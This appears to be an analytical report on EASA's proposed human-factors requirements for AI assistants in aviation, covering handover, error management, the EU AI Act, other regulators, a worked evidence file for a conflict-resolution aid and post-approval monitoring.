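The entry for Level 1A seems too lenient. EASA's examples include a conflict-detection tool that uses AI to analyse climb profiles. EASA sees no need for new human-factors guidance because the controller's work stays the same. But in Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment, an inaccurate detection aid made controllers worse at finding a particular conflict. If machine learning changes which conflicts a familiar tool misses, controllers may need new training even though the screen looks the same.

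### Sharing tasks, handing over and managing errors

The designer fixes the division of tasks in advance at Level 2A, but the division can change during the work at Level 2B, so EASA considers communication essential at that level. A Level 2B system should be able to maintain its own picture of the situation, support the operator's picture, propose alternatives and accept changes to the division of tasks.

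For example, the applicant would need to show that when a controller takes back a climbing aircraft from a Level 2B system, the system stops issuing clearances to that aircraft, alerts the controller to any it has already sent, and adjusts its plans for other aircraft. The trial should also cover the case in which the controller takes the aircraft back while the pilot is reading back one of the system's clearances.

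A system may also need to hand work back because it has reached its limits. EASA wants it to monitor whether its inputs are within the conditions for which the developer has guaranteed its performance (EXP-05), and whether its outputs and confidence are within acceptable limits (EXP-06 and EXP-07). The operator should then get information about unsafe conditions in time to act (EXP-19).

These objectives do not set a minimum warning time. The head-on conflict described earlier required almost four minutes' notice, but other conflicts would require less or more. The applicant therefore has to work out the time for each kind of task and show that ordinary operators can respond within it.

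EASA's approach to errors resembles CS 25.1302. The design should avoid provoking errors, tolerate those that still occur, and help people notice and correct them. If the system fails, it should help the operator understand what has failed and what to do.

Operators should also learn procedures for responding when the system reports low confidence or unsuitable conditions (EXP-18). This training is worthwhile, but it doesn't prepare them for a bad proposal that comes without any sign of trouble.

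Other objectives deal with gaps in competence and the risk of de-skilling. Slides by Waller show that EASA has moved over-reliance out of the ethics assessment and into human factors. This seems right, because applicants can test for over-reliance, while an ethics questionnaire would mostly collect opinions about it.

EASA admits that teams of people and AI create complexity it is "not able to fully comprehend as of today". That is a good reason to approve Level 2 systems slowly and to expect the objectives to change once people have used a few of these systems.

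### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts safety components of aircraft and other equipment covered by the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation law, from most of the Act's direct duties. Article 108 instead amends the Basic Regulation so that future rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step towards such rules.

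The requirements are in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, and cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret and override its output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely.

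Stopping a system safely can be difficult in the air. When the Ethiopian Airlines crew turned off the 737 MAX's stabiliser motor, they also lost the electric trim that could have made the aircraft easier to control. An applicant should therefore show what state the aircraft or traffic will be in after the operator stops the system, and whether the operator can manage that state.

Article 14 also says that overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. Explaining the bias in a training manual may not be enough, because a controller who can define it may still accept a plausible but wrong turn suggested by the AI. Aviation rules could usefully go further and require evidence from trials.

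In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the Official Journal of the European Union published the final text on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Most of these duties would otherwise have applied from August 2026 or August 2027.

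This delay matters less for a cockpit assistant than for AI that an airline uses to recruit staff, because the Act applies directly to recruitment AI. For the cockpit assistant, the important date is when the EU adopts the aviation rules. The omnibus also amends the Basic Regulation, so applicants need to use the latest version of both laws.

### The United States, Britain and ICAO

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out a strategy but has no list of objectives for applicants comparable to EASA's. The FAA wants to introduce AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service.

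The FAA also advises against personifying AI and prefers to treat it as a tool for which people are responsible. EASA, by contrast, bases Level 2 on people and AI working as a team. The FAA's language makes responsibility clearer, but it could lead developers to overlook problems that arise when software and a person divide a task. EASA's language draws more attention to those problems, but it could suggest that software can share responsibility as a colleague would.

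The two agencies' approaches may still converge. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the FAA was in the group that helped develop NPA 2025-07, along with Amazon, Thales, CAE and Boeing.

The EU AI Act does not apply in the UK, where the CAA has adopted the government's five general principles for AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to challenge a decision. A maintenance organisation would need more detail than these principles provide to know whether its trial of an inspection tool was large enough.

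ICAO sets international standards that its member states turn into national rules, so an applicant normally deals with a national or European regulator. ICAO's 2021 manual on human performance covers technology in general and has no separate approval process for AI. In its paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA suggests that regulators agree on common terms and questions, such as what a system should not be used for. It does not recommend that other countries copy its framework.

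### An evidence file for a conflict-resolution aid

Barry Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* lists 165 requirements in eight areas, which give applicants a practical way to organise their evidence. The requirements are broader than a regulator's because they also cover working practices and staff well-being, which can affect whether people detect an AI's errors.

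Designers have applied the requirements to three prototypes, two for the cockpit and one for a control tower. Early results suggest that design teams find the requirements acceptable and can use them at different stages of development. But the same research project produced both the requirements and the prototypes, and the test was whether designers gained new insights. Nobody has shown that following the requirements reduces errors in service.

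Suppose an air navigation service provider wants approval for a Level 1B aid. A machine-learning model predicts how aircraft will climb, and an optimiser proposes one turn or change of altitude for each conflict. The controller can accept, change or reject the proposal and gives any clearance by radio.

The file starts with the intended use. The aid is for conflicts 5 to 12 minutes away between airliners in en route airspace. It is not for use around thunderstorms or when position data is late, and it doesn't replace the existing conflict alert. The provider then collects evidence in each of Kirwan's areas.

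| Area | What the provider needs to show | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | The aid suits the work controllers actually do | Changes made after trials with new and experienced controllers |
| Roles and responsibilities | Everyone knows who decides and who can turn the aid off | Procedures tested by tactical and planning controllers |
| Sense-making | Controllers understand a proposal and what it leaves out | Planted errors found with and without explanations |
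| Communication | Proposals arrive clearly and at a suitable time | Trials during busy radio traffic |
| Teamworking | The aid fits into the work of the whole team | Trials in which two controllers disagree about a proposal |
| Errors and failure management | Controllers catch bad proposals and can continue without the aid | Miss rates and recovery times |
| Competencies and training | Controllers can work unaided and know the aid's limits | Results from unaided sessions and sessions with bad proposals |
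| Organisational readiness | The provider has enough staff and can act on problems | A staffing plan and a named manager who can withdraw the aid |

Suppose 40 controllers in a simulator each face five bad proposals, each with a different kind of error. They miss 30 of the 200 errors, or 15%. In 18 of those misses, the aid used an out-of-date altitude. Controllers miss 45% of the altitude errors and only 7.5% of the rest. If the provider reports only the 15% average, the aid may look acceptable because the average hides this difference.

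The provider should fix the altitude problem before asking for approval. The aid could show the age of its data, or a separate conventional program could compare the aid's altitudes with the radar's and block proposals where the two disagree. The provider would then repeat the trial with new traffic, since controllers may remember the original errors.

Before the trial starts, the applicant should also decide what miss rate is acceptable, because people who have spent years developing an aid may find almost any result encouraging. In the safety assessment, the applicant must explain how the design protects against the errors that controllers still miss.

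This example also shows why a file needs to address a particular group of operators. Results from a trial with forty experienced controllers at one centre are good evidence for that centre. Another provider with different airspace, staffing or training would probably need to repeat at least some of the trial.

### Monitoring after approval

EASA wants applicants to provide a way to record what the system did and how people interacted with it (EXP-09). Recording should start automatically, and the data should be good enough to reconstruct any departure from expected behaviour. The provider would use the data to check that controllers are using the aid safely. The developer would use it to check whether the model still performs as expected, and accident investigators would need it to establish what happened. Only systems on aircraft need crash-resistant storage, and only for investigations.

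Developers need to monitor both individual inputs and how common each kind of input is. Suppose the climb model is wrong by an average of 150 feet a minute for lightly loaded aircraft and 400 for heavily loaded ones. If heavily loaded aircraft increase from 10% to 30% of traffic, the model's average error rises from 175 to 225 feet a minute. Checks on individual flights would miss this change because each aircraft is within the approved weight range.

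The provider also needs to monitor how controllers respond to the aid's proposals. If they normally change or reject 15% of 2,000 proposals a week, the weekly count of changes and rejections should usually be between about 270 and 330. A drop to 180 would be too large to attribute to chance. The aid may have improved, or controllers may be checking it less carefully. Replaying a sample of accepted proposals would help the provider determine which.

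NPA 2025-07 does not allow safety-related systems to learn while in service. Halldale reports that developers can train an updated model offline and introduce it through a controlled change. An update can make the remaining errors harder to notice, so the provider should repeat some of the human trials after a significant update.

EASA says investigators may also need extra voice recordings or images of what an operator did at a workstation. These raise the same privacy concerns as sensors that monitor operators, so the provider should agree with staff on access and deletion before it installs the equipment.

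### Are the requirements too costly or vague?

An applicant could reasonably complain that EASA's objectives are vague. Applicants and regulators may disagree about what words such as "relevant" and "timely" require, so a regulator might reject a trial that the applicant has already paid for. EASA planned only a "light" impact assessment for the whole rulemaking task, although the task could affect airlines, manufacturers, maintenance organisations, airports and training schools.

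Trials could be hardest for small organisations. A trial with 40 controllers for two days each takes 80 working days, not counting instructors and simulator time, and a small provider may not employ 40 controllers. Providers that buy the same aid could share a larger trial and each run a smaller local one, but they would have to agree that their operations are similar enough.

EASA says the amount of evidence should depend on the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. It also recommends early, non-binding discussions between applicants and regulators, which should help avoid late surprises. Strict numerical requirements would not suit every system, but a regulator could reduce uncertainty by publishing worked examples of evidence it has accepted or rejected, with commercial details removed.

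The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, is more worried about authority. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that might give AI "even limited" operational authority in safety-critical work. This position is hard to reconcile with Level 2B, where a system can act without prior approval. The association also considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace how they reach a decision.

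EASA says its proposal classifies systems by their authority and initially limits how critical their functions can be. It also expects explanations and human-centred design to help operators intervene safely. These measures deal with some of the risk but do not settle the disagreement, because the association objects to giving AI this authority at all.

A complete ban on operational authority for AI would be stricter than the rules for conventional automation, which already allow Airbus's normal flight-control law to limit a pilot's commands to prevent a stall. The unions have a stronger case on traceability, since engineers can explain a hand-written protection much more fully than a large neural network. A reasonable compromise for Level 2B would be to begin with actions that people can easily reverse and require strong evidence before allowing others.

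The association also wants pilots to control how companies use data from their flights, through collective consent and compensation for commercial use. EASA's proposal includes requirements for data quality and traceability, but these do not cover who should profit from the data.

Doubts about AI extend beyond unions. Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI* reports that about two-thirds of respondents to EASA's survey had reservations and rejected at least one proposed use. Their concerns included AI's performance limits and liability.

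The argument over Level 2 may remain theoretical for some time. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve a Level 2 system before 2035. He advises training organisations to concentrate on Level 1 for now.
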